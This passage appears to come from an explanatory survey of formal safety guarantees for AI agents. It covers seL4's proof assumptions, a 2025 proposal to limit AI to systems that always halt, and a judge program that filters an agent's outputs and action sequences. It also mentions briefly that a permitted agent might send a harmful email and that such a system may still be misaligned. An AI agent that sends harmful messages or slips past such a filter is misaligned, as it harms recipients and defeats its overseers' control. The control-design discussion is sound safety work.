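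The guarantee depends on how people set up the system. If they allow an agent to send email, seL4 will not stop it from sending a harmful one. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further conditions. The hardware must work as the model describes, and devices that write directly to memory must not misbehave. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are unproved and must be correct. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through timing. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but they consider the assumptions about hardware and unverified code much more likely to fail.

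#### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI systems to those that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network qualifies, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. Suppose a program called a judge can decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If every input has L bits, we could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with the judge. This makes the guarantee decidable, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking every input may be far too much work. They also stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

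The limit on input length is essential. For any Turing machine M, Pérez-Acle describes a program that outputs 1 on input n if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether the program always outputs 0.

A more practical version of the proposal places the judge between the network and the outside world. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. The system therefore never releases an output the judge rejects, whatever the network computes, and the proof only has to cover this filter.

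An agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop. The filter is safe without this counter, because an agent that never finishes an output never releases a bad one. The counter matters for usefulness, because it guarantees that the agent answers by a deadline rather than just eventually. They also suggest a penalty that grows as the agent keeps running, which gives it a reason to stop but does not force it to.

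Melo and colleagues consider the judge the main practical difficulty, because somebody has to express human values as a program. For an agent, the judge also has to evaluate whole sequences of actions, since checking each action separately cannot enforce a policy such as "no Send after FileRead".
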